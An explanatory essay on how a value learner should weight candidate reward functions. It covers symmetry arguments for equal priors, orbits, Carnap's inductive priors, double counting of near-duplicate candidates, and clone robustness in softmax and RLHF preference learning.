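# When symmetry between candidate reward functions justifies weighting them equally

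## What are weights on reward functions, and why does a value learner need them?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. For some tasks, an engineer can write the rule down. In chess, it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For most of what people want done, nobody knows how to write it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. In value learning, a system instead tries to infer a person's reward function from choices, demonstrations or statements, so that it can act on it.

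The evidence rarely singles out one reward function, so a value learner has to keep several candidates. It gives each one a weight, a number by which it multiplies that candidate's reward when combining the rewards. If nothing seems to tell the candidates apart, whether the learner should weight them equally depends on what makes them alike and on what the weights mean.

Take an assistant that plans journeys for one person. Each journey saves some minutes, T, and some dollars, M, compared with the way the person usually travels, and the person cares about nothing else. The reward function is then

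R = wT + (1 − w)M,

where w lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The assistant can look up T and M for any route, but it does not know w. At w = 0.5 a minute is worth a dollar to this person. At w = 0.2 a minute is worth 25 cents, and at w = 0.8 it is worth four dollars. Each value of w is a different candidate reward function.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a real journey planner that infers travellers' preferences from the trips they take, which reflect trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. On a road network with some 200 million states, the learned rewards improved route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. Inverse reinforcement learning is value learning from observed behaviour, given a model of how reward produces behaviour. Economists have done much the same for decades under other names.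 Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who study workers' choices between job offers and health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions.

An assistant that has a reward function for a person can immediately score a tram line that opened this morning. If it instead copied the person's policy, which is the rule for which action to take in each state (or how probable each action is), it would have no past trips on the new line to learn from.

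### From choices to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated a person's actions as evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. The learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the candidates before it uses the evidence, and then applies Bayes' rule. For a candidate R and a record of behaviour D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

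Here P(R) is the prior, which represents the learner's initial uncertainty about the reward function. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with reward function R would have behaved as the record shows, and P(R | D) is the posterior. Since P(D) is the same for every candidate, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents this procedure as a way to implement three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for beneficial AI: the system's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

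The likelihood needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. In state s, the person takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a, if they act as well as possible from then on (later rewards usually count for somewhat less). For a single journey Q is just the reward of the journey. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best.

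Rawat and Rust trace the formula to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on discrete choice. In that tradition, people choose what is best for them, and their choices look random because the observer cannot see parts of their reward. In machine learning, the randomness usually comes from an extra reward for varied behaviour. Kang proves that the two explanations give exactly the same choice probabilities when their scales are matched, so no record of behaviour can be used to tell which is correct.

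Suppose the assistant considers only two candidates, w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, and the person can take an express train (T = 10, M = 0) or a coach (T = 0, M = 10). If w = 0.8, the train is worth 8 and the coach 2; if w = 0.2, these values are reversed. With β = 0.2, a person with w = 0.8 takes the train with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2 × 6)), about 77%, and a person with w = 0.2 takes it with probability 23%. If the person takes the train, an assistant that began with equal probabilities now puts 77% on w = 0.8. One that began with only 20% on w = 0.8, perhaps because most of its other users are thrifty, now puts 45% on it, and 73% if the person takes the train a second time. When the candidates predict different behaviour, as they do here, more data will usually bring the two assistants' probabilities closer together.

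All of this depends on β. The same formula, with two options, is the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training language models on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to using a single fixed β there, because human errors are often systematic and depend on the situation. They use a second language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias shaped a given choice, and lower β as that probability rises. This makes sense under Bayes' rule, because at β = 0 every candidate reward function gives the choice the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior.

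### Why the prior outlasts the data

More data does not always narrow down the reward function, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose they accept a train that saves 10 minutes for an extra $5, so 10w > 5(1 − w), which means that w is above 1/3. They refuse a taxi that saves a further 10 minutes for an extra $30, so 10w < 30(1 − w), and w is below 3/4. Every w between 1/3 and 3/4 explains both decisions perfectly, and these values make up the feasible set, the set of reward functions that explain the observed behaviour equally well. If the person makes the same two decisions every day for a year, the feasible set does not change.

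Then a ferry opens that saves 10 minutes for $10. The person would want it if w is above 1/2 and not otherwise, and the feasible set contains values on both sides. By Bayes' rule, for any two candidates R₁ and R₂ in the set,

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂),

because their likelihoods are equal and cancel. So within the feasible set the assistant is back to its prior. If it spreads its probability evenly over w from 1/3 to 3/4, the average w is about 0.54 and it books the ferry. If it puts two thirds of the probability below 1/2, spread evenly on each side, the average is about 0.49 and it does not.

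A noisy chooser can be more informative than a perfect one, because how often they choose each option shows how much better one is than the other. But the frequencies depend on β as well as on w. If the person takes the train that saves 10 minutes for $5 on 73% of mornings, they could be fairly erratic, with β = 0.2 and w = 0.67, or steadier, with β = 0.5 and w = 0.47. The first person wants the ferry and the second does not. Watching the same two routes for longer wouldn't distinguish these people, but watching a different pair would.

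In larger problems the gap exists even when β is known. An early paper on the problem, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which a policy keeps returning to one state, from which the next step leads at random to that state or one of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives an everyday example in which someone puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person might want the vase in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

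Rawat and Rust show by counting that behaviour does not determine the reward function. A city with 100 junctions, three exits from each, and a separate unknown reward for every exit has 300 unknowns. Complete knowledge of the person's policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must add up to one. Watching the person for longer cannot supply the other 100. Kang gives a short proof that whole families of altered reward functions leave softmax behaviour unchanged. Rawat and Rust also stress that reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour once the environment changes, which is just when the assistant needs them.

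Economists often close the gap by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Kang regards this as a harmless normalisation that leaves the model able to represent the same preferences as before. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions elsewhere. Kang's view seems right for someone who only wants to describe behaviour in the environment they observed. The warning matters more for a value learner, which has to act in situations that the person it learns from has not yet met.

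A learner that returns a single reward function without mentioning probabilities still needs a way to break ties between candidates, and this acts as an implicit prior. For example, Ng and Russell added a penalty on large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, whose density falls off exponentially with the size of the reward.

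### Probability or share of influence

So the candidates need weights, but giving R₁ and R₂ a weight of 0.5 each can mean two things. Let R₁ = T, the reward function of a person who cares only about time, and R₂ = M, that of a person who cares only about money. The weights can be probabilities, in which case the person is one of these two people and the assistant does not know which. They can also be shares of influence, in which case the assistant is certain that the person cares about time and money equally, so w = 0.5.

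Both assistants maximise the same expression, 0.5T + 0.5M. As long as neither can learn anything more about the person, they also do the same things. The reason is a piece of linearity, which Ramachandran and Amir use in a theorem about this situation. Fix a policy. The total reward to expect from it is a sum over states: how often the policy visits the state (with later visits counting for less), times the reward there. How often the policy visits a state has nothing to do with which reward function is correct. So the average of the totals under R₁ and R₂ equals the total under the average of R₁ and R₂:

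0.5 V(R₁) + 0.5 V(R₂) = V(0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂),

where V(R) is the total that the policy earns under R. This holds for every policy, so the policy that is best on average across the candidates is the one that is best for the average candidate. It follows that only the average matters. An assistant that thinks w is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, one that thinks every w from 0 to 1 equally probable, and one that knows w to be 0.5 will all plan the same journeys.

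The equivalence breaks down as soon as the assistant can ask. Add a tram to the train and the coach:

| Journey | Minutes saved (T) | Dollars saved (M) | 0.5T + 0.5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express train | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coach | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tram | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without asking a question, both assistants book the tram, for a reward of 6. Now suppose the assistant can first ask "time or money?", and the interruption reduces the person's reward by 1 whatever their preferences. On the probability reading, the person answers "time" or "money" and the assistant books the train or the coach accordingly. Either journey is worth 10, so the person ends up with 9, which is better than 6. On the share reading, the person answers "both, equally", which gives the assistant no new information. It still books the tram, and the person ends up with 5 instead of 6.

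The most that a question can be worth is the difference between choosing after the answer and choosing before it:

E[max R(a)] − max E[R(a)],

where the maximum is over actions a, and E is the average over the candidates, using their probabilities. Here that is 10 − 6 = 4. On the share reading there is only one candidate, the two terms are equal, and the question is worth nothing. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the person's answer is right with probability q, the journey it points to is worth 10q on average, so the answer changes the booking only if q is above 0.6, and it repays its cost only if q is above 0.7.

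Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about an online shop that does not know how its customers will respond to suggestions. By keeping a probability distribution over the unknown, the shop can calculate the value of trying something out. Brown and colleagues built a robot that uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, which it would have no reason to do if its weights were shares of influence. The robot draws many reward functions from the posterior and calculates, for each state, how much its current best-guess policy might lose under them. It takes a figure near the high end of these losses, the 95th percentile in some experiments, and requests a demonstration in the state where that figure is highest. It stops asking once the figure is below a set threshold in every state.

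The two readings also need different kinds of justification. A lack of information might conceivably support equal probabilities, but it is hard to see how it could support equal shares, because the assistant could not find out by watching people catch trains how much influence each reward function ought to have.

### Indifference and invariance

In practice, researchers often use equal probabilities by default. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a researcher who is "completely agnostic", with each state's reward equally likely to be anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. For a researcher who knows a little more, they suggest other priors, such as one concentrated near zero if most states have little or no reward, or one with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. Brown and colleagues also use a uniform prior, and say only that other priors could include knowledge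 of the task or the demonstrator.

The default is based on an old rule, the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Laplace built his account of probability on cases about which we are "equally undecided", and John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921. If one knows only that a coin has two sides, the principle gives each side a probability of 1/2.

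"No reason to distinguish" is vague, and the usual way to make it more precise is through symmetry. Something is invariant under a transformation if it stays the same, as a square does when turned by 90 degrees. Here, the assistant's information has to stay the same. Suppose the assistant has not yet watched the person, and we swap minutes and dollars throughout the problem. This swaps the candidates w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. If everything the assistant knows stays the same, it faces the same problem with the candidates' names swapped, so it would be inconsistent to give one of them more probability than the other.

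That "if" is hard to satisfy. Most assistants would know something about what people earn in an hour, and the exchange does not preserve this information. Counting the money in cents would also break the pairing, though it would change nothing about the person. So we need to settle when a symmetry of this kind holds between candidate reward functions, and whether it is then enough to justify weighting them equally.

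## When does a symmetry force equal weights on a finite list?

Swapping minutes and dollars connects only two candidates, w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. The argument extends to any finite list if the available transformations can take each candidate to every other.

Call the candidates R₁, …, Rₙ, and let G be a group of transformations that rearrange them. A group is a set of reversible transformations that contains the inverse of each and the result of doing any two in turn. Assume first that the prior does not change under the group, so that P(gR) = P(R) for every transformation g in G and every candidate R. Assume also that for any two candidates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, some g in G turns Rᵢ into Rⱼ. Then

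P(Rⱼ) = P(gRᵢ) = P(Rᵢ).

This holds for every pair, so all n probabilities are equal, and because they add up to 1, each of them is 1/n.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, proves in two lines that the weights must be equal if swapping any two labels leaves the prior unchanged. A smaller group of symmetries is also enough. Suppose one candidate rewards only speed, another only low price, and a third only comfort. Their weights must be equal if the prior stays the same when speed replaces low price, low price replaces comfort, and comfort replaces speed.

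The usual defence of the first assumption is the physicist E. T. Jaynes's rule that the same information should lead to the same probabilities. The second assumption is a factual claim about the list, and it is often false.

### Lists with several orbits

Suppose the assistant books seats on a train with three carriages, A, B and C, which differ only in their letters as far as it knows. The person has one fixed wish, for either a side of the train or a carriage, and the assistant does not know which. That makes five candidates (left, right, A, B and C), each with a reward of 1 for a seat that fits and 0 for any other.

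Mirroring the train exchanges left and right, and relabelling the carriages exchanges A, B and C. Neither operation turns a wish about sides into a wish about carriages. The list therefore falls into two orbits, where an orbit is all the candidates that the group can turn one given candidate into. The proof works inside each orbit and stops at its edge. It gives the candidates the weights p, p, q, q, q, with

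2p + 3q = 1,

and this leaves one number free. Equal weights of 1/5 satisfy the equation. So do p = 1/4 and q = 1/6, which split the probability evenly between the two kinds of wish. In general, a list with k orbits leaves k − 1 numbers free.

The free number can determine which ticket the assistant should buy. Suppose one ticket lets the person pick a side on boarding but assigns the carriage at random, and another lets the person pick the carriage but assigns the side at random. The first has an expected reward of 2p + q and the second p + 3q. With equal weights these are 0.6 and 0.8, so the assistant buys the second. With p = 1/3 and q = 1/9 they are 0.78 and 0.67, so it buys the first. The first ticket is better when the probability that the person cares about sides exceeds 4/7, and the mirror and carriage-letter symmetries do not constrain that probability.

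*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses orbits of this kind for reward functions over the states of an environment. The transformations permute the states, so an orbit contains every way of assigning the same rewards to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example with eight states and the rewards 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, where the 3 belongs to the state in which the agent has shut down. The orbit has 1,680 members, and the shutdown state has the reward 3 in 210 of them. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives a reward function in another orbit, because permuting the states never changes the sizes of the rewards. Symmetry between states therefore does not determine the weights of the infinitely many orbits.

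Equal weights require the first assumption of the proof even within an orbit. Turner and colleagues compare actions by counting how many members of each orbit favour each one. They note that this weights the members equally, although designers may in practice be more likely to specify some than others.

### What has to be symmetric

Thorstad thinks that such counts tell us little about which values an agent is likely to have. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another reward function in the same orbit. But he denies that someone with the first set of values could easily have ended up with the second, given how people acquire their values. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. This raises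 the share that favours crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to harm the old lady.

The exchange preserves the form of the list but reverses nearly everything we know about people, so it fails Norton's standard for a genuine symmetry. Under that standard, the two descriptions must cover exactly the same possibilities and differ only in notation, and the exchange that turns the first into the second must also turn the second into the first. When both conditions hold, any reason to favour one candidate has an exact counterpart in favour of the other.

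For a value learner, this standard applies first to the candidates themselves. Swapping minutes and dollars turns w into 1 − w. If the list contained 0.2 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the swap would turn 0.7 into 0.3, which is not on the list. The list would still have two candidates, but this symmetry would give no reason to weight them equally.

The background evidence also has to match, including evidence nobody thought to write down, such as the fact that this person has just installed a budgeting app.

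The model of human choice must also respect the symmetry, or a balanced record of behaviour will make the weights unequal. Suppose a person takes the express train once and the coach once. If β = 0.2 for everyone, this record is equally probable under w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, so the weights stay equal. But suppose thrifty people choose more erratically, perhaps because fares are harder to compare than timetables, so that β is 0.2 for w = 0.2 and 0.5 for w = 0.8. The same two journeys then raise the weight of w = 0.2 from 50% to 80%, because someone who chooses more consistently would rarely take both.

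A puzzle in van Fraassen (1989), *Indifference*, shows how symmetry can determine a probability when everything relevant matches. After a storm, a traveller wants to cross a river using islands and five bridges, each of which had an even chance of surviving, independently of the others. A boat wants to go downstream, which it can do only where bridges have fallen. The boat has the same pattern of routes as the traveller, with "standing" and "fallen" exchanged, and exactly one of the two can get through. So each has a probability of 1/2 of getting through, which we can work out without checking all 32 combinations of bridges. If each bridge instead had a 60% chance of surviving, the map would be just as symmetric, but the exchange would no longer preserve the evidence, and the traveller's chance would be about 66%.

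### No evidence of a difference, or evidence of none

The assistant may have equal evidence for two candidates because it has studied both and found them equally well supported, or because it has studied neither. Norton separates these two cases. The principle of indifference needs only a lack of grounds for preference, whereas in a physical symmetry every fact favouring one outcome has a corresponding fact favouring the others. For dice and darts, he says, physical symmetry is the more reliable guide to probabilities.

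Van Fraassen finds that early probability theory conflated ignorance of causes with a hypothesis about them. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli argued that the planets' orbits could not lie so close to one plane by chance. Each of the six known planets orbited within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. If equal angles had equal chances, the probability of this would be (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. His equal chances can be read as a response to having no information about the causes, or as a hypothesis that no cause favoured any angle, which is a claim about nature and could be false.

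De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, compare two coins. We know that one is fair. The other might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed, and we have no idea which. Exchanging heads and tails leaves our information about either coin unchanged, so a symmetric prior has to give heads probability 1/2 for both. In their view, this hides the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. With the fair coin, we are indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, so an extra cent on one of them ought to settle the choice. With the unknown coin, we are undecided because we have no basis for choosing, and an extra cent need not settle the choice.

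For a single toss, one probability cannot show whether equal weights reflect evidence or a lack of it. Over a series of cases, a prior can express some of this difference through how much it changes with new evidence. Suppose an assistant considers every proportion of thrifty people among its users equally probable. After meeting one thrifty user, it raises the probability that the next is thrifty from 1/2 to 2/3. If it had already seen a survey of 1,000 users in which 500 were thrifty, it would also start at 1/2, but with evidence for that probability, and meeting one more thrifty user would raise it to only 0.5005.

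This calculation assumes that the prior is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the users does not change the probability of a pattern of outcomes. Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable prior over an endless series of yes-or-no cases is equivalent to a prior over one unknown proportion, with each case an independent draw at that proportion.

Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, argue that this commits people to more than their evidence supports. In their example, different people toss the same coin, and their technique may affect the result, but we know nothing that distinguishes one person from another. One bet pays 1 if the first toss is heads and the second tails, and another pays 1 for the reverse. Since the evidence is symmetric, neither bet is better. A third bet pays 1/2 in either case. Under any single exchangeable prior, it is worth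 as much as either of the others. Payments are in units of utility, so ordinary risk aversion makes no difference. Yet someone who suspects that the two people toss differently might prefer the third bet, because it pays the same whichever person is more likely to toss heads. A single prior cannot accommodate this preference, because it treats the tosses as identical when we only lack evidence that distinguishes them.

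A defender of single priors can reply that if technique varies at random, it only adds to the chance involved, and hedging against it gains nothing. Epstein and Seo agree about that case, but their suspicious gambler has no probabilities for the techniques at all. The dispute is about whether it can be reasonable to have none. The same question arises when a value learner treats a person's choices on different days as draws from one reward function. The learner may have no reason to distinguish Mondays from Fridays and still not know whether the person wants the same things on both days.

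Norton goes further and argues that someone completely ignorant about R₁, R₂ and R₃ is just as ignorant about "R₁ or R₂" as about R₁, and should believe both to the same degree. No probability distribution that gives every candidate some weight can do this. He considers the principle of indifference close to a platitude and blames its paradoxes on the added requirement that beliefs be probabilities. The proof of equal weights assumes that requirement when it starts from a prior. An assistant without probabilities can't calculate an average reward to maximise, so it has a practical reason to adopt some before it books a seat. But this doesn't show that ignorance makes those probabilities equal.

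### More symmetry can mean less learning

A prior with more symmetry may not be more cautious. Suppose there are three states, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible reward functions. The learner finds out that the first two states are good and has to judge the third.

Suppose the prior must stay the same when we flip any single state between good and bad. Flips can turn any of the eight reward functions into any other, so each gets 1/8. Now suppose the prior must stay the same only when we reorder the states. The reward functions then fall into four orbits, one for each possible number of good states. If we also choose to give each number of good states the same probability, each orbit gets 1/4, split equally among its members.

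| Good states | Reward functions in the orbit | Weight of each, unchanged by flips | Weight of each, unchanged by reordering and uniform over the proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Once the learner knows that the first two states are good, only two reward functions remain, one where the third state is good and one where it is bad. The first prior gives them equal weight, so the third state is good with probability 1/2, as before. Under the second prior, that probability is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

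The example comes from Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the same eight cases. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap considers a longer series. After 100 good cases out of 100, the first prior still gives the next case a 1/2 probability of being good, while the second gives 101/102. The first would also give 1/2 after 100 bad cases. Carnap rejected the first prior because using it means never letting experience affect expectations.

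To see what the extra symmetry removes, start with reordering and add just one more transformation, which exchanges good and bad in all three states at once. There are then two orbits. The all-good and all-bad reward functions get a weight a each, and the six mixed ones get b each, with 2a + 6b = 1. After two good states, the third is good with probability

a / (a + b).

The learner is certain that the third state is good if b = 0, and certain that it is bad if a = 0. The number that symmetry leaves free therefore determines how far the learner generalises and in which direction. If flipping a single state also counts as a symmetry, the two orbits merge and a must equal b, so the learner does not generalise.

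Carnap thought there were compelling reasons for ignoring the order of the cases, but he denied that indifference could justify equal weights for the orbits, because they "show very conspicuous differences", as three good cases do from two good and one bad. He defended equal weights by their consequences instead. Later he allowed a whole family of priors, governed by a number λ. With two kinds of outcome, a learner that has seen s cases, s₁ of them good, gives the next a probability of (s₁ + λ/2) / (s + λ) of being good. After two good cases this is 3/4 for λ = 2 and about 0.55 for λ = 20. All these priors ignore order, so symmetry under reordering can't be used to choose between them.

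The no-free-lunch theorems are machine learning's version of this result. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average. David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the uniform distribution is in effect "an explicit assumption that learning is impossible". That seems right, since under this distribution past mornings provide no information about the next one.

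The same thing happens when the rewards of different states are independent under the prior, as with the uniform prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest for an agnostic researcher. Behaviour can still give information about the rewards of several states, because people act with later rewards in mind. But if the observed behaviour gives no information about a state's reward, the distribution over that reward stays at the prior, however much the learner finds out about the other states.

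The journey planner avoids this problem because its model, with a single unknown w, rules out almost every way of assigning rewards to journeys. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model, and argue that we can justify such a method only relative to the model. Equal weights over w may then do little harm, since most of the generalisation comes from the model.

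Ignoring the order of the states is also a substantive assumption. Carnap justified it by arguing that inductive logic should treat individuals alike except where the evidence records a difference between them. With reward functions, the evidence usually does record a difference between states. If a household robot's owner likes having a cup and a plate on the shelf, the robot may reasonably give a probability of 3/4 or more to the owner liking a bowl there, but it should not do the same for a lit candle.

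## What happens when a candidate is counted twice?

Equal weights also depend on how the candidates are listed. Suppose the assistant starts with two candidates, w = 0.8 and w = 0.2, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Then an engineer adds w = 0.21. The two thrifty candidates disagree only about journeys that cost between 25 and 27 cents for each minute saved. Equal weighting now gives each candidate 1/3, so the total weight on thrifty candidates rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about the person.

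Counting a candidate twice can change what the assistant books. Suppose a faster train saves 10 minutes for an extra $8, which is worth paying if w is above about 0.44. With two candidates, the average w is 0.5 and the assistant books the faster train, but adding a near-copy of the thrifty candidate lowers the average to 0.40, so it doesn't. If the list has n nearly identical thrifty candidates, the candidate with w = 0.8 gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so whoever writes the list can make that weight as small as they like.

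Data can partly offset the effect of double counting. In the earlier example, one trip on the express train multiplied the odds on w = 0.8 by 3.3, more than enough to cancel one extra copy. But among candidates that explain the behaviour equally well, the effect of the copy remains no matter how much data is collected.

The symmetry argument doesn't support the weights of 1/3, because 0.21 has no mirror image on the list. Those weights come only from counting entries. An assistant that knew only that there were three candidates might have no better way to weight them, but this one knows their values of w.

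Sometimes the count is evidence. If the engineer had picked three past users at random and estimated w for each, finding that two were thrifty would be some evidence that thrift is common, and removing the near-copy would discard that evidence. The count may also matter when weights are shares of influence among several people, since people who want nearly the same thing still count separately. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) contrast elections, where equal treatment of voters is essential, with benchmarks for AI models, where tests need not count equally.

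If a candidate is counted twice only because of how someone wrote the list, the obvious remedy is to merge the copies. When two entries give every journey the same reward, the assistant keeps one of them. Merging near-copies requires a cutoff. If the assistant merges candidates whose values of w differ by 0.01 or less, 0.21 joins 0.2 but 0.211 stays separate, so a difference of 0.001 moves the thrifty weight from 1/2 to 2/3. And if a list runs from 0.20 to 0.80 in steps of 0.01, each candidate is close enough to merge with the next, so only one would be left.

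Any such rule also needs a measure of distance, and choosing one means deciding which differences between reward functions matter. The values 0.98 and 0.99 are as close together as 0.20 and 0.21, but a minute is worth $49 at 0.98 and $99 at 0.99, so those two candidates disagree about many expensive journeys. The assistant could instead measure how often two candidates recommend the same journey, but it would then have to decide which journeys to include and how often each comes up. Two candidates for a household robot might agree about every object except a lit candle. They are near-copies if we count the objects they agree about, but not if we consider how much harm a mistake could do.

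Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user. They point out that equal weights already reflect assumptions about the space, for instance that all the items are equally unlike one another. So a learner that counts candidates without choosing a distance in effect treats 0.2 as no closer to 0.21 than to 0.8.

### Similar options in softmax choice

The softmax formula has the same fault, because it counts options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) credits this point to the economist Gerard Debreu (1960), among others. In the paper's example, a person can walk round an obstacle to the left or right, and both paths are equally good. Softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the one already there, the probability of going left falls to 0.25.

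An online experiment tested this with a small grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. In a separate group of 37 people, who saw one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left. Softmax, adjusted for the first group's slight preference for the right, predicts 23%. Treating the three right-hand paths as a single option predicts 47.5%. The result is clearly inconsistent with 23% and consistent with 47.5%, though the sample is too small to rule out some effect from the extra paths.

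For a value learner, this distorts the inferred reward function as well as the predictions. In the example of the express train and the coach, one trip on the train raised the probability of w = 0.8 from 50% to 77%. If the timetable lists the coach twice, under two company names, the same choice raises it to 83%, because under softmax, turning down two coaches is stronger evidence than turning down one. If the person takes one of the coaches instead, the probability of w = 0.2 rises to only 70%, compared with 77% if the coach were listed once. As Bobu and colleagues explain, a learner using softmax infers too much from choices with few similar alternatives and too little from choices with many.

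Their correction, called LESS, divides each option's usual softmax term by how much similar company it has:

P(a) ∝ exp(R(a)) / Σ s(a, a′),

where the sum runs over all the options, including a itself. The similarity s(a, a′) falls off as the features of the two options move apart, at a rate set by a bandwidth σ. If σ is tiny, each option is similar only to itself. If σ is huge, all options are equally similar. Either way the denominators are equal and cancel, which leaves ordinary softmax. The correction therefore works only at bandwidths in between, and Bobu and colleagues choose σ from how the available paths are spaced.

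They also tried the method on a robot arm that people guided by hand while it carried a mug. The arm has too many possible paths to list, so the learner has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of them. The team drew ten samples at each of several sizes and checked whether the learner's conclusions agreed. For one person's demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than softmax with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and there was no clear difference at 300 or 1,000. When they pooled the demonstrations of all 12 people, softmax was more consistent. They suspect that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the softmax result every time, in which case its consistency would not show that its conclusions were correct.

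### Near-duplicates in comparison data

Near-copies are common in the data used to train language models. For a given question, a model tends to produce a few kinds of answer, each in many paraphrases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the number of versions of an answer depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people prefer. Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but doing this for paraphrases is harder.

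The standard method chooses the rewards that make the annotators' comparisons most probable under the two-option softmax formula, or Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, this method ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the pool, so the score depends on how many copies of each other answer the pool contains.

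Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show how this can change the winner in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, using an example with three answers. From best to worst, 40% of annotators rank the answers a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. The table gives the probability that a random annotator prefers the row's answer to the column's, with some noise in each choice.

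| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with c entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With one copy of each answer, a comes first. Adding a second copy of c puts b first instead, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c, while c itself stays last.

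This reversal happens only when annotators disagree. If they all shared one reward function and chose as the formula assumes, the better of two answers would be chosen more often against every alternative, and extra copies could not change the ranking. When annotators disagree, a single reward function has to compromise between them, and the compromise depends on the pool of answers. So the copies here change how much influence each person has, whereas in the journey planner they changed the probabilities of hypotheses about one person.

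In voting theory, the requirement that copies should not matter goes back to T. N. Tideman's 1987 work on elections. Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to near-copies and to learned rewards. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of answers and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of one already on the list has two effects:

- the learned reward of every answer already on the list changes by at most δ;
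- the new answer and its neighbour get rewards within δ of each other.

The definition assumes that the comparisons match the true rates in the population both before and after the addition. Otherwise the new answer might add useful data, in which case the rewards should change. The example with a, b and c shows that the standard method fails, because the copy of c is at distance zero from the original and still changes the rewards, so no ε is small enough.

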